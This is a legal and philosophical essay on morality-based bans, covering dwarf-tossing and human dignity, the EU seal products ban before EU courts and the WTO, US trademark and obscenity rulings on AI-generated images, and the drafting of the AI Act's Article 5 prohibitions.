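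In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted that some things may be bad even though they wrong nobody, and called them "free-floating" evils. He thought they could hardly ever justify criminal punishment, because a person who freely consents has no complaint, and neither does anyone else. But he was troubled by an example from the writer Irving Kristol, who had asked whether liberals would allow gladiators to fight to the death in a stadium if the fighters and the crowd were all willing. Feinberg suggested that such crowds might become callous and dangerous to other people, which would make the spectacle harmful.

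Frydman also compared dwarf-tossing to the games of the Roman circus, but a throw of three metres onto an air bed is a much weaker case for a ban. His better argument of the same type was that one man's advantage could not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. Other people with dwarfism had not consented. If the shows led customers to mistreat them in the street or refuse them jobs, Feinberg's principles could support a ban. The protests by the French association show that many of them were offended, but Frydman cited no evidence of further harm, and the Conseil d'État, which found the offence in the show itself, did not ask for any.

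### Whose dignity, and who defines it

*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and those based on people's power to choose. Wackenheim, however, also appealed to dignity. Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword, in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), explain how both sides could do so by distinguishing dignity as empowerment, which supports a person's right to make choices, from dignity as constraint, which limits those choices to uphold values the person may not share. Wackenheim relied on empowerment and the mayor on constraint. Omega is an even purer case of constraint, because the German court did not claim that the game degraded any player.

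Beyleveld and Brownsword prefer empowerment. They follow the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim the freedom and well-being needed for action, and must therefore grant the same to others. People can generally waive the protection of rights that exist for their own benefit, so Wackenheim could let customers throw him as long as this did not violate anyone else's rights. The EU's 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images also fits this view, because it applies only if the person shown has not consented. Supporters of constraint can reply that some protections fail if people may waive them, since someone who badly needs money may agree to almost anything. Wackenheim had few other offers, but that is also a reason not to take away the work he had.

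In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague restatements of respect for persons and their autonomy, or mere slogans. As a description of the law, this does not fit Wackenheim's case, because he would have won if dignity had meant only respect for his autonomy. The Conseil d'État relied on dignity to overrule his free choice, so the concept must have had some content of its own. Macklin's complaint about slogans is harder to dismiss, because the court devoted only a sentence or so to explaining why the show offended dignity.

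Her critics have tried to say what dignity adds. Suzy Killmister, in *Dignity: not such a useless concept* (2010), defines it as the capacity to live by one's own standards and principles. This explains how hospital staff can humiliate a patient who cannot make decisions, a wrong that autonomy alone does not capture well. But it would not have helped the mayor, since working for a living was one of Wackenheim's own standards. Michael Rosen, in *Dignity* (2012), points to another strand of dignity, the right not to be degraded or humiliated. That is closer to Frydman's objection to drunken customers handling a man like luggage, but it leaves open whether the man may accept such treatment if he does not find it humiliating.

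Christopher McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008) finds that courts share a minimum core of what dignity means: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the individual, not the other way round. Beyond that core, courts disagree about what dignity requires, and each can use the word to bring in the values of its own legal system. The core cannot settle Wackenheim's case, because the mayor could say that throwing a man for fun fails to respect his worth, and Wackenheim could say that a state which exists for the individual should have let him work. McCrudden's account explains Omega better, because the Court could agree with Germany that dignity matters without deciding whether laser games offend it.

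### Repugnance as a reason

Many people in France objected to dwarf-tossing because the idea revolted them, without needing a theory of dignity. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, defended such reactions in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in important cases it expressed a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people could give a complete argument against incest or eating human flesh, and he did not think this made their horror any less justified.

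Frydman's history of French taste is a problem for this view. If the French of a century earlier were more shocked by erotic shows than by displays of people with unusual bodies, repugnance led them to condemn what the law now permits but not what Frydman considered an outrage. Kass could say that the later reaction was wiser, but he would need a standard other than repugnance to show it.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argues that disgust is a poor basis for law. Disgust centres on contamination, and majorities have often directed it at groups whose bodies or habits they disliked, including Jews, women and gay men. She contrasts it with indignation, which rests on a judgment that someone has done wrong or caused harm, and which other people can therefore examine. In Wackenheim's case, viewers may have been disgusted by the customers' behaviour, but they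 may also have been uncomfortable at the sight of his body. A law based on that discomfort could keep people with dwarfism off the stage altogether, including actresses like Mimie Mathy.

Most of Frydman's reasons pass Nussbaum's test, because they concern what the customers did and how the organisers advertised the event. His view that accepting pay made a degrading performance worse passes less clearly. Nussbaum's earlier essay on taking money for bodily services, *Whether from Reason or Prejudice* (1998), recalls that people once considered it shameful for opera singers to perform for pay, a prejudice that Adam Smith discussed in the eighteenth century. If dwarf-tossing is wrong, the pay may be part of the exploitation. But the payment cannot show that the work is degrading, and it was a large part of why Wackenheim valued the job.

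## Seal products: a moral ban before European courts and the World Trade Organization

The EU banned most seal products from its market. French mayors could ban dwarf-tossing itself, but the EU could not ban most of the seal hunting that troubled its citizens, because it took place in other countries, above all Canada. Inuit organisations and fur traders challenged the ban in the EU courts, and Canada and Norway challenged it at the WTO.

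### The 2009 ban and its exceptions

Since 1983, the EU had banned commercial imports of skins from harp and hooded seal pups. In 2006, the European Parliament asked for a ban on all products from these two species. The legislators went further in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* (2009), which covers every species of seal, sea lion and walrus, and everything made from them, including meat, oil and fur. From August 2010, traders could sell such products in the EU only under one of two exceptions, and a third let travellers bring some in:

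- Inuit and other indigenous communities could sell products of their traditional hunts if these contributed to the communities' subsistence.
- Hunters who killed seals under national law, solely to manage marine resources sustainably, could sell the by-products on a non-profit basis.
- Travellers could occasionally bring in goods for themselves or their families.

The recitals describe seals as sentient beings that can feel pain, distress and fear, and refer to the "serious concerns" of the public about how hunters kill and skin them. The legislators accepted that hunters might be able to kill seals without unnecessary suffering but, citing a 2007 opinion of the European Food Safety Authority, thought it impracticable, or at least very difficult, to check consistently that they did. They also rejected labelling, which they considered costly and less effective. The ban on products from commercial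 hunts is categorical largely because the legislators doubted that anyone could enforce a conditional one.

### From moral concern to the internal market

The EU has no general power to legislate on morality or animal welfare. It based the seal ban, like the Biotech Directive, on its internal market power, now Article 114 of the treaty. The AI Act rests largely on the same article.

The legislators' argument began with public objections to seal hunting, which had led several member states to ban seal products or plan to, while others left the trade free. The European Commission (2008) proposed to replace these measures with a single set of rules. Otherwise, a company could sell seal-oil capsules in one state and not in the next. The legislators also claimed that the problem affected goods unrelated to seals, because consumers could not easily tell seal oil from other omega-3 oils, or seal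 fur from other furs, and might avoid all of them.

The European Parliament's official summary, *Trade in seal products*, accordingly describes the regulation as a means of removing obstacles to the internal market, not as a law against cruelty. It also records that Denmark, whose kingdom includes Greenland, abstained in the Council, as did Romania and Austria.

Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organisation of Canada's Inuit, challenged the regulation together with hunters, fur traders and others. Despite the exception for Inuit hunts, the organisation feared that Inuit hunters would suffer if the ban destroyed overall demand for sealskin. The first obstacle was access to the courts. As A-LAW's *The trade in Seal Products and the WTO* (2023) explains, the Court of Justice classed the regulation as a "legislative act" in case C-583/11 P. Private parties can challenge such an act directly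 only if it concerns them individually, and these applicants could not show that it did.

The applicants had meanwhile also challenged the Commission's detailed rules for applying the ban, arguing that the regulation behind those rules was invalid. This time the courts examined the substance. The applicants argued that the EU had used an internal market power to protect animals. The General Court rejected this argument in case T-526/10 in 2013, holding that if the conditions of Article 114 are met, legislators may rely on that article even when animal welfare is decisive for their choices. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in case C-398/13 P in 2015.

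Those conditions require some evidence about national laws. Differences between the laws must obstruct trade, or be likely to, and the EU measure must be designed to remove or prevent the obstacle. The mere existence of differences, or a theoretical risk that they will disturb trade, is not enough. For seal products, the courts accepted the bans that some states had passed and others were preparing as sufficient evidence. The EU did not have to wait until most states had legislated.

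The applicants' arguments based on fundamental rights also failed. The Court of Justice held that the right to property does not protect a commercial opportunity, such as the chance to go on selling in a particular market. It did not treat the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, on which the applicants relied, as binding.

This reading of Article 114 gives moral campaigners an indirect route to an EU-wide ban, because they need to persuade only a few national parliaments. The resulting differences between national laws allow the EU to act, and it may harmonise them by prohibiting the trade everywhere. Article 114 requires a real market problem but sets almost no test for the moral reason behind the solution.

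### The limit set in Tobacco Advertising

A ban based on Article 114 can be annulled if there is no market problem for it to solve, as the first Tobacco Advertising judgment (case C-376/98) shows. In 2000, at Germany's request, the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. National laws differed, and the Court accepted that public health could be a decisive factor in the legislators' choices. But it held that Article 114 (then Article 100a) gives the EU no general power to regulate the internal market, and that a measure must genuinely improve the conditions in which that market works.

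Much of the directive could not do so. It banned advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays, and in cinemas, which did not make it easier to trade those things across borders. It also left states free to adopt stricter rules and did not guarantee free circulation for products that complied with it. The Court indicated that a ban limited to newspapers and magazines could have been lawful, since these cross borders. The legislators passed a narrower directive in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

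The seal regulation avoids both defects. It deals with goods that traders ship between states, and its Article 4 forbids states to obstruct the sale of products that comply. A member state that wanted to ban sealskin altogether must now admit coats from qualifying Inuit hunts. The regulation frees little trade compared with what it prohibits, so the claim that it improves the market depends heavily on the argument about similar-looking products. The recitals support that argument with a plausible account of how consumers behave but cite no study of it.

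The contrast also suggests that the EU would probably struggle to use Article 114 to ban dwarf-tossing, however much national laws differed, because a show in a local discotheque involves little trade between member states. A ban on laser games would be easier to base on Article 114, since the Bonn laserdrome used equipment from another member state.

### "Public morals" in WTO law

Canada and Norway relied on the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, the GATT. It forbids members to favour one foreign country's products over another's (Article I:1) or domestic products over imports (Article III:4). Article XX(a) nevertheless allows measures "necessary to protect public morals". The opening paragraph of Article XX, the chapeau, adds that a member must not apply such a measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail,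 or to a disguised restriction on trade.

The WTO's definition of "public morals" comes from US–Gambling, a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought against American bans on remote betting. The case fell under the treaty on services, which contains a similar exception. The panel, which hears a dispute first, defined public morals as the standards of right and wrong conduct that a community or nation maintains, or that others maintain on its behalf. These standards can vary with time and place, and each member has some freedom to define them according to its own values. The EU Court of Justice took much the same approach in Omega when it let Germany apply its own conception of dignity.

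In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American bans were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The United States still lost on one point, because it could not show that the bans treated foreign and domestic companies alike in remote betting on horse races. A federal statute appeared to let domestic companies take such bets.

### The seal ban before the Appellate Body

The seal ban discriminated in effect, although its text did not single out any country. About 90% of Greenland's people are Inuit, and the panel found that virtually all of Greenland's seal products could enter the EU under the Inuit exception. Hunts in Canada and Norway are mainly commercial, so most of their products could not. The exception for marine management was likely to help hunters in Sweden but hardly anyone in Canada or Norway. The EU therefore needed Article XX(a) as a defence.

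In *European Communities* (2014), its reports on the two complaints, the WTO's Appellate Body first had to settle what the ban was for. Norway argued that the ban had several aims, including protecting Inuit communities and managing marine resources. Based on the regulation's text and drafting history, the Appellate Body found that the ban had one principal objective, to address the EU public's moral concerns about seal welfare. It found that the legislators had accommodated the other interests only to soften the ban's effect on them.

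Canada objected that the EU had not shown a risk to public morals specific to seals, since Europeans accept animal suffering in slaughterhouses and other hunts. The Appellate Body rejected this argument, holding that a member need not prove a risk to its morals as it would a risk to health, and may protect similar moral interests to different degrees. The ruling makes such bans easier for governments to defend. If Canada was right about the suffering of other animals, the EU's position may be inconsistent, but people can sincerely hold an inconsistent moral belief, and a trade tribunal is badly placed to correct it.

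To decide whether the ban was necessary, the Appellate Body had to weigh the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and how far it restricted trade, and then compare it with any alternatives that Canada and Norway proposed. The Appellate Body refused the two countries' request to set a minimum level of contribution and found it enough that the ban made some contribution, for example by reducing demand for seal products. The main alternative would have let sellers enter the market if they met animal welfare standards and certified and labelled their products. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this alternative was not reasonably available to the EU.

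This conclusion is open to doubt. In July 2008 the Commission proposed allowing trade where killing methods offered "reasonable guarantees" against avoidable suffering, to give hunting countries a reason to improve their methods. It made this proposal about seven months after the food safety opinion that the legislators later cited to show that checks on killing methods would not work. But the EU did not have to adopt a weaker measure just because the Commission had once thought it feasible, and hunters on sea ice are difficult to supervise.

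The ban passed the first two stages. At the third, under the chapeau, the Appellate Body reversed the panel's reasoning because the panel had borrowed its test from another treaty, but it reached the same result by its own analysis. It asked whether treating Inuit and commercial hunts differently could be reconciled with the aim of addressing concerns about seal welfare. The EU did not dispute that the exception's criteria, such as who hunts and for what purpose, had nothing to do with seal welfare. Inuit hunts can cause the same suffering that the European public objects to. The EU had explained why it wanted to protect Inuit livelihoods, but not why this prevented it from doing anything more for the welfare of the seals Inuit hunters kill.

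*Sealing the Deal*, published by the American Society of International Law, summarises two further faults that the Appellate Body found. The exception was worded so loosely that products of hunts that were really commercial might qualify, and the EU had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use it. The EU pointed out that Greenland's Inuit had better-organised marketing, but the Appellate Body did not see why this made conditions in the two countries relevantly different.

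According to the WTO's summary of the case, the EU did not appeal the finding that the marine management exception treated Canadian and Norwegian products less favourably than domestic ones.

### How inconsistent exceptions defeat a ban

In both US–Gambling and the seal case, the tribunal accepted the moral aim, but the law failed because of its exceptions. A tribunal will hesitate to tell a society that its moral belief is mistaken or insincere. It can much more easily compare what a law forbids with what it allows and ask for a reason for the difference.

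In its defence, the EU presented seal welfare as the ban's one principal aim. This gave the ban a clear moral objective but made the Inuit exception look like a departure from it. The exception would have been easier to justify if the EU had shown that the European public also regarded respect for indigenous livelihoods as a moral duty, because the ban would then have expressed two moral commitments in tension with each other. The panel, however, found that the Inuit and marine management interests were not grounded in the concerns of EU citizens.

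An exception may still serve a purpose unrelated to the ban. The Appellate Body did not require the EU to drop its exception for the Inuit, and it called the link to the ban's aim one of the most important factors, but not the only one. For other moral bans, including those in the AI Act, the case suggests asking whether the reason for each exception relates to the wrong that the ban addresses. If it does not, the legislator should be able to show that it has limited that wrong within the exception as far as it reasonably can. EU law similarly requires national restrictions on trade to pursue their aim consistently and systematically.

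Some commentators think the decision left public morals without any boundaries. Serpin, in *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, describes their fear that governments will disguise protectionism as morality. The fear is reasonable at the first stage, where a government can largely prove its moral concern from its own legislative record. But the chapeau gives some protection, since a protectionist law usually has to spare domestic producers, as the marine management exception did. It gives less protection against a country that has no producers to spare and can ban a product completely.

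The Appellate Body also did not decide whether a state may protect its public morals against conduct abroad. The regulation expressly addresses hunting outside the EU, but neither side had argued the point.

### The 2015 amendment and the unfinished review

The EU had until 18 October 2015 to comply. It did so mainly by making the regime stricter, through an amendment that the European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* (2020) attributes to the WTO rulings. In the amended text, the European Union removed the marine management exception entirely. Inuit and other indigenous hunters kept theirs, on three conditions:

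- The community has traditionally conducted the hunt.
- The hunt contributes to the community's subsistence, which can include earning an income, and is not primarily commercial.
- The hunters have "due regard to animal welfare", taking account of the community's way of life and the hunt's subsistence purpose.

An independent body recognised by the Commission must certify that each product meets these conditions. If a hunt turns out to be primarily commercial, the Commission can limit or prohibit sales of its products.

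These changes answer the Appellate Body's criticisms on paper, but it is unclear exactly how much suffering the "due regard" condition on welfare permits. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the original case for the ban. In 2009, the legislators rejected a conditional system because they thought it impractical to check hunters consistently, but they now rely on certificates that Inuit hunters have paid due regard to welfare. Canada and Norway gained little for their commercial sealers, who remain excluded. The clearest losers were hunters inside the EU, who could no longer sell their by-products.

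Those hunters have since pressed for change. FACE, the European hunters' federation, complains in its *Fitness Check on the EU Seal Trade Regulation* that people may hunt seals but not sell them, although seal populations have recovered in parts of northern Europe and cause serious losses to coastal fisheries. In May 2024 the Commission began a "fitness check", a review of whether the rules still serve their purpose. By November 2025 it had published only a summary of its public consultation, according to Humane World for Animals' *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025), a letter from campaign groups.

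The letter presents that summary as clear evidence that EU citizens still support the ban. But the European Commission's *Factual Summary Report of the public consultation and call for evidence* warns that the responses are not a representative sample of the population. People choose whether to answer such consultations, and many who do have strong views or an interest in the outcome.

The final report was still delayed in October 2026, according to Seals, Stigma and Survival, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark. If the EU restores the marine management exception to help its own hunters and fisheries, Canada and Norway could challenge it on the same ground that succeeded before. To avoid that, the EU would have to open the exception to comparable hunts abroad or explain how selling these products is compatible with the public's concern for seals.

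## Immoral trademarks and AI-generated obscenity in the United States

The United States defended its betting bans at the WTO by appealing to public morals, but its own courts seldom accept morality as a sufficient reason to refuse a patent or trademark, or to punish someone for an image. In patent law, this is because Congress has not told the courts to judge an invention's morality, though it could. For trademarks and images, it is because the First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and Congress cannot override the Constitution with an ordinary statute.

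### Patents and Justice Story's "sound morals"

American patent law once had a moral test, which Justice Joseph Story set out in *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), a Massachusetts circuit court case about a pump. The defendant argued that his rival's patent was invalid unless the pump was better than ordinary ones. Story told the jury that the statute's word "useful" required only that an invention not be "frivolous or injurious to the well-being, good policy ...". New ways to poison people, promote debauchery or make assassination easier could not be patented. Nobody had called the pump immoral, so the remark about morals did not affect the case, but courts followed it for well over a century.

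American courts used patent law's moral utility requirement mainly against gambling machines and deceptive products, as Spiel (2018) recounts in *Deceptive Patents*. In 1889, a court rejected a patent on a toy racecourse because people had so far used it only in bars and saloons. The objection to gambling faded as Americans came to accept it, and the Patent Office's appeal board dropped the objection in 1977. The rule on deception lasted longer. In 1900, an appeals court invalidated a patent on a method of putting spots on tobacco leaves because the spots served only to pass the leaf off as a superior one from Sumatra.

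The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, abandoned that rule in Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang (1999). The patent covered a drinks dispenser with a transparent bowl on top. The bowl held an imitation fluid that did not spoil, while the machine mixed the real drink from syrup and water out of sight, so customers would think their juice came from the bowl. The court gave two reasons for accepting the invention as useful. First, many products are valuable because they imitate something else, as cubic zirconia imitates diamond. Second, policing deceptive trade is the job of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, unless Congress makes deceptive inventions unpatentable.

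Spiel objects that people who buy imitation diamonds usually know what they are getting, whereas the dispenser misleads customers at the moment of purchase. This is a fair criticism of the court's first reason, but it does not affect the second. Refusing the patent would not have protected juice buyers, because every manufacturer would have been free to copy the dispenser.

Congress has enacted one exclusion with a moral basis, which since 2011 has barred patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The Patent Office's manual for examiners, USPTO's *2105 Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019), quotes the congressman behind the wording as saying that it covered human embryos and fetuses but not genes, stem cells or animals with human genes. Most of the inventions that caused disputes in Europe therefore raise no moral question in American patent law. In 1988, the office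 granted Harvard a patent on its cancer-prone mouse, with claims to non-human mammals in general. In 2014, the Federal Circuit refused a patent on clones such as Dolly the sheep because Dolly was genetically identical to an existing sheep, not because cloning was wrong. The law firm Potter Clarkson concludes in *Comparing EPC Article 53(a) and US patent law in gene editing ethics* that morality now plays "no meaningful role" in American patent examination.

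### Trademarks and viewpoint discrimination

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, used to bar the registration of marks that disparage people or contain "immoral" or "scandalous" matter. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, owners could still use a refused mark but had weaker legal protection against imitators. Although the bar, like a European patent refusal, withheld a benefit without forbidding anything, the Supreme Court struck it down.

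The objection was viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech on a subject differently according to the opinion it expresses. American courts almost never allow this. A city that refuses all political posters on its buses is restricting a subject, but it discriminates by viewpoint if it refuses only those that criticise the mayor.

Matal v. Tam (2017) began when the Patent and Trademark Office refused to register the name of the rock band The Slants because it considered the name a slur against Asians. The band's members were Asian American and wanted to reclaim the word. As SCOTUSblog explains, the bar on disparaging marks allowed a mark that was positive about a person but not a derogatory one. According to The National Law Review, a plurality of the justices agreed that the bar was based on viewpoint and that such bars violate the First Amendment.

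Two years later, Erik Brunetti won the same argument for his clothing brand, FUCT. According to Justia's summary of *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), something is "immoral" if it is "inconsistent with rectitude, purity, or good morals", so the statute let people register marks that endorsed society's morals but not marks that defied them. For example, the office had registered "D.A.R.E. to resist drugs and violence" but refused "You can't spell healthcare without THC". All nine justices agreed that the bar on "immoral" marks discriminated by viewpoint.

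The government offered to refuse only vulgar marks, whatever opinion they expressed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), three justices would have accepted this for the word "scandalous", but the majority said doing so would mean rewriting the statute. The majority also declined to weigh the benefits of the registration ban. *First Amendment News*, published by the free speech organisation FIRE, describes Justice Kagan's position as "no balancing, no exceptions" once a law discriminates by viewpoint.

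This reasoning would invalidate any general clause on morality applied to speech, even with better evidence of what the public thinks, because such a clause has to distinguish ideas that respect accepted morals from ideas that do not. Whether the reasoning should apply to the refusal of a benefit is more debatable. The legal scholar Tushnet (2019), in *Iancu v. Brunetti, No. 18–302*, thought the ruling was the best result available after *Tam* and welcomed the Court's retreat from treating a refused registration as a penalty for speech.

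Bars on registration that rest on other grounds have survived. The office may still refuse deceptive marks, such as "Lovee Lamb" for car seat covers made of synthetic material, an example that Spiel discusses. In Vidal v. Elster (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a rule against registering a living person's name without that person's consent. Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" for T-shirts. The rule does not discriminate by viewpoint because it applies equally to flattering and insulting marks. The justices also relied on the rule's long history in trademark law.

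The EU, by contrast, kept its morality bar in a case about a similar mark. A film company applied to register "Fack Ju Göhte", the title of its successful German school comedy, and the EU's trademark office refused because it considered the title contrary to accepted principles of morality. In February 2020, the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal in case C-240/18 P. The Court accepted that freedom of expression matters in trademark law, and it faulted the office for judging the words in the abstract instead of examining how German speakers reacted to them. Several million people had seen the film, its title had apparently caused no controversy, and the Goethe Institute had used the film for teaching.

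Brunetti might therefore have won in Europe too if he could show that the public did not mind his brand. But European authorities could still reject a mark that shocked most of the public, whereas in the United States the shock would be irrelevant.

### The 2002 ruling on virtual child pornography

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which the Supreme Court defines by three conditions. The work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by contemporary community standards, it must depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), however, the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

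Child pornography is a separate exception with a different justification. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Court allowed states to ban its distribution even when it is not obscene, because making it involves the abuse of a child and circulating it harms the child again. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession at home as well. It distinguished Stanley, reasoning that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control what people think.

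In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck this extension down in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). The ban reached material that was not obscene, and nobody had abused a child to make it, so neither exception applied. The government offered four further reasons, which the full opinion in a later case, LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), sets out with the Court's replies:

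- Abusers might use the images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government may not ban speech for adults because it might reach children.
- The images might encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection, and said that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough.
- Virtual images might sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since few pornographers would risk prosecution if a legal substitute sold equally well.
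- Prosecutors might be unable to prove that a real image was real. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law. It forbids people to produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene images of minors, and expressly applies even if the minors do not exist.

### Anderegg: obscene images from an AI model

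Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, became the test case for that law. Prosecutors say he used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Anderegg*, he claimed a right to produce as well as possess such images privately at home.

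In early 2025, the district judge dismissed the possession charge under Stanley and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had conceded that the images depicted no actual child and could not be linked to one, so Ferber and Osborne did not apply directly.

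The prosecutors tried to distinguish Stanley by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the judges observed that the films in Stanley had almost certainly done so too. The prosecutors also argued that Stanley covers only pornography with adults. The judges answered that the ruling depended on where the material was rather than what it showed. The government otherwise repeated arguments that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002, and an appeals court cannot overrule that decision.

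The resulting law depends on whether the child is real, whether the image is obscene and where the accused keeps it:

| Sexual images | Making and distributing them | Possessing them at home |
|---|---|---|
| Of real children | Can be a crime | Can be a crime |
| Of fictional children, obscene | Can be a crime | Protected under Anderegg |
| Of fictional children, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

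Anyone who generates an image with AI on a laptop at home both makes and possesses it, so prosecutors could often avoid the constitutional problem by charging production instead of possession. The district judge let the production charge stand, and the Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether he was right. If courts uphold that charge, the right to possess such images will protect few people who generate their own.

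Two of the three appeals judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. The government's fourth argument has become much stronger since 2002, because AI images can now pass for photographs. Justice Thomas wrote then that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if technology made it impossible to prosecute real abuse. The two judges also raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset for training image generators, and if demand for AI images creates demand for real ones as training material, the case starts to resemble Osborne.

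That argument would need evidence about how developers obtain such images, and the record contained none. The evidence on whether viewing virtual images leads to abuse is also weak. The Seventh Circuit's search of the research was inconclusive. One official study found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence, but this does not show that the images caused it.

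The decision binds federal courts only in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, and the other three charges against Anderegg remain. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) thinks the present scale of AI-generated material justifies reconsidering the reasoning of 2002. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (November 2026) called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

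### Fake images of real people

The law differs when a fake image shows a real person. The 1996 law also banned "morphed" images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. Nobody challenged that part in the 2002 case, but the Supreme Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to those in Ferber.

Legislatures still have to write bans clearly, as a Colorado case shows. A young teenager was accused of using AI to combine photographs of three classmates with artificial nude bodies. *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court held that the state's child pornography law, as it stood at the time, did not cover the images. The ruling concerned the statute's wording, not the First Amendment, and the legislature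 had since amended the law.

For images of adults, legislators have relied on consent. Every state prohibits distributing authentic intimate images without the subject's consent, and the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld such laws in 2019 and 2020, largely to protect privacy. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also covers AI-generated images of identifiable people, as does the EU's 2026 ban.

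The privacy argument is weaker for fakes, because a fake reveals nothing true about the person's body. Supporters of a ban can answer that the victim suffers much the same humiliation and loss of control over their sexual image as with a real one. They can also argue that a fake deceives viewers who think it is real, but this argument fails when the maker labels it as fake. A ban that covers labelled fakes therefore has to be justified by the harm to the person shown and the lack of consent.

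Deception alone may not justify a ban either. In Kohls v. Bonta (August 2025), a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much political speech.

A ban based on human dignity in general would be even less likely to survive in court. In 1985, the Seventh Circuit struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography that presented women as subordinate to men, although the judges accepted that such material could contribute to women's unequal treatment. The city had approved one view of women and outlawed another, which is viewpoint discrimination. A state that banned AI-generated sexual images of fictional adults as degrading would face the same objection.

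Such a state could still ban the obscene ones, at least outside the home. In CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. Prosecutors did not have to show that the drawings harmed a child. American law still treats an offence against community standards as a sufficient reason to punish obscenity.

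## The AI Act's first eight prohibitions

In Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators described eight practices and attached conditions to each that determine how much the Act forbids. They did not use a test like the one in American obscenity law, which still depends on what a community finds patently offensive. They negotiated the wording for almost three years and argued hardest about police use of AI.

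### How the legislators made the list

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained four prohibitions. The first two barred AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited people's age or disability, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The third barred public authorities from social scoring. The fourth barred the police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other bodily features, except in three kinds of serious case. The proposal left emotion recognition legal, subject at most to safety requirements and a duty to inform people.

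The EU's data protection authorities thought this list too short, and in June 2021 they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places and on most emotion recognition. National governments cared more about preserving police powers. Their joint position of December 2022 extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added people in social or economic hardship to the protected vulnerable groups, but kept the exceptions for live identification by the police.

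The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It wanted to ban live identification in public places without exception, and centre-right members failed in their attempt to restore the exceptions for police. Parliament also added four practices to the list: predicting crime, scraping facial images, sorting people into sensitive categories by their biometric data, and recognising emotions at work, in education, in policing and at borders.

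Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 after about three days of talks. Parliament kept all four additions in some form but gave up its total ban on live identification. The governments kept three exceptions for the police and accepted safeguards on their use. The compromise narrowed two of Parliament's additions. The ban on predicting crime now covers only predictions about individuals that rest "solely" on profiling or personality traits, and the ban on emotion recognition no longer mentions the police or borders.

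### Rules that apply to the whole list

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) are the main aid to interpreting the prohibitions, and appeared two days after these began to apply. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading because the prohibitions interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. The EU Court of Justice may disagree. In the chimera case, a European patent board refused to read exclusions narrowly by default, although it was interpreting a different treaty.

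Seven of the eight prohibitions bar companies and authorities from placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Point (h), on live identification, bars only use, so a company may sell such a system to the police. "Use" includes misuse, so an employer who uses a system to read workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids that use.

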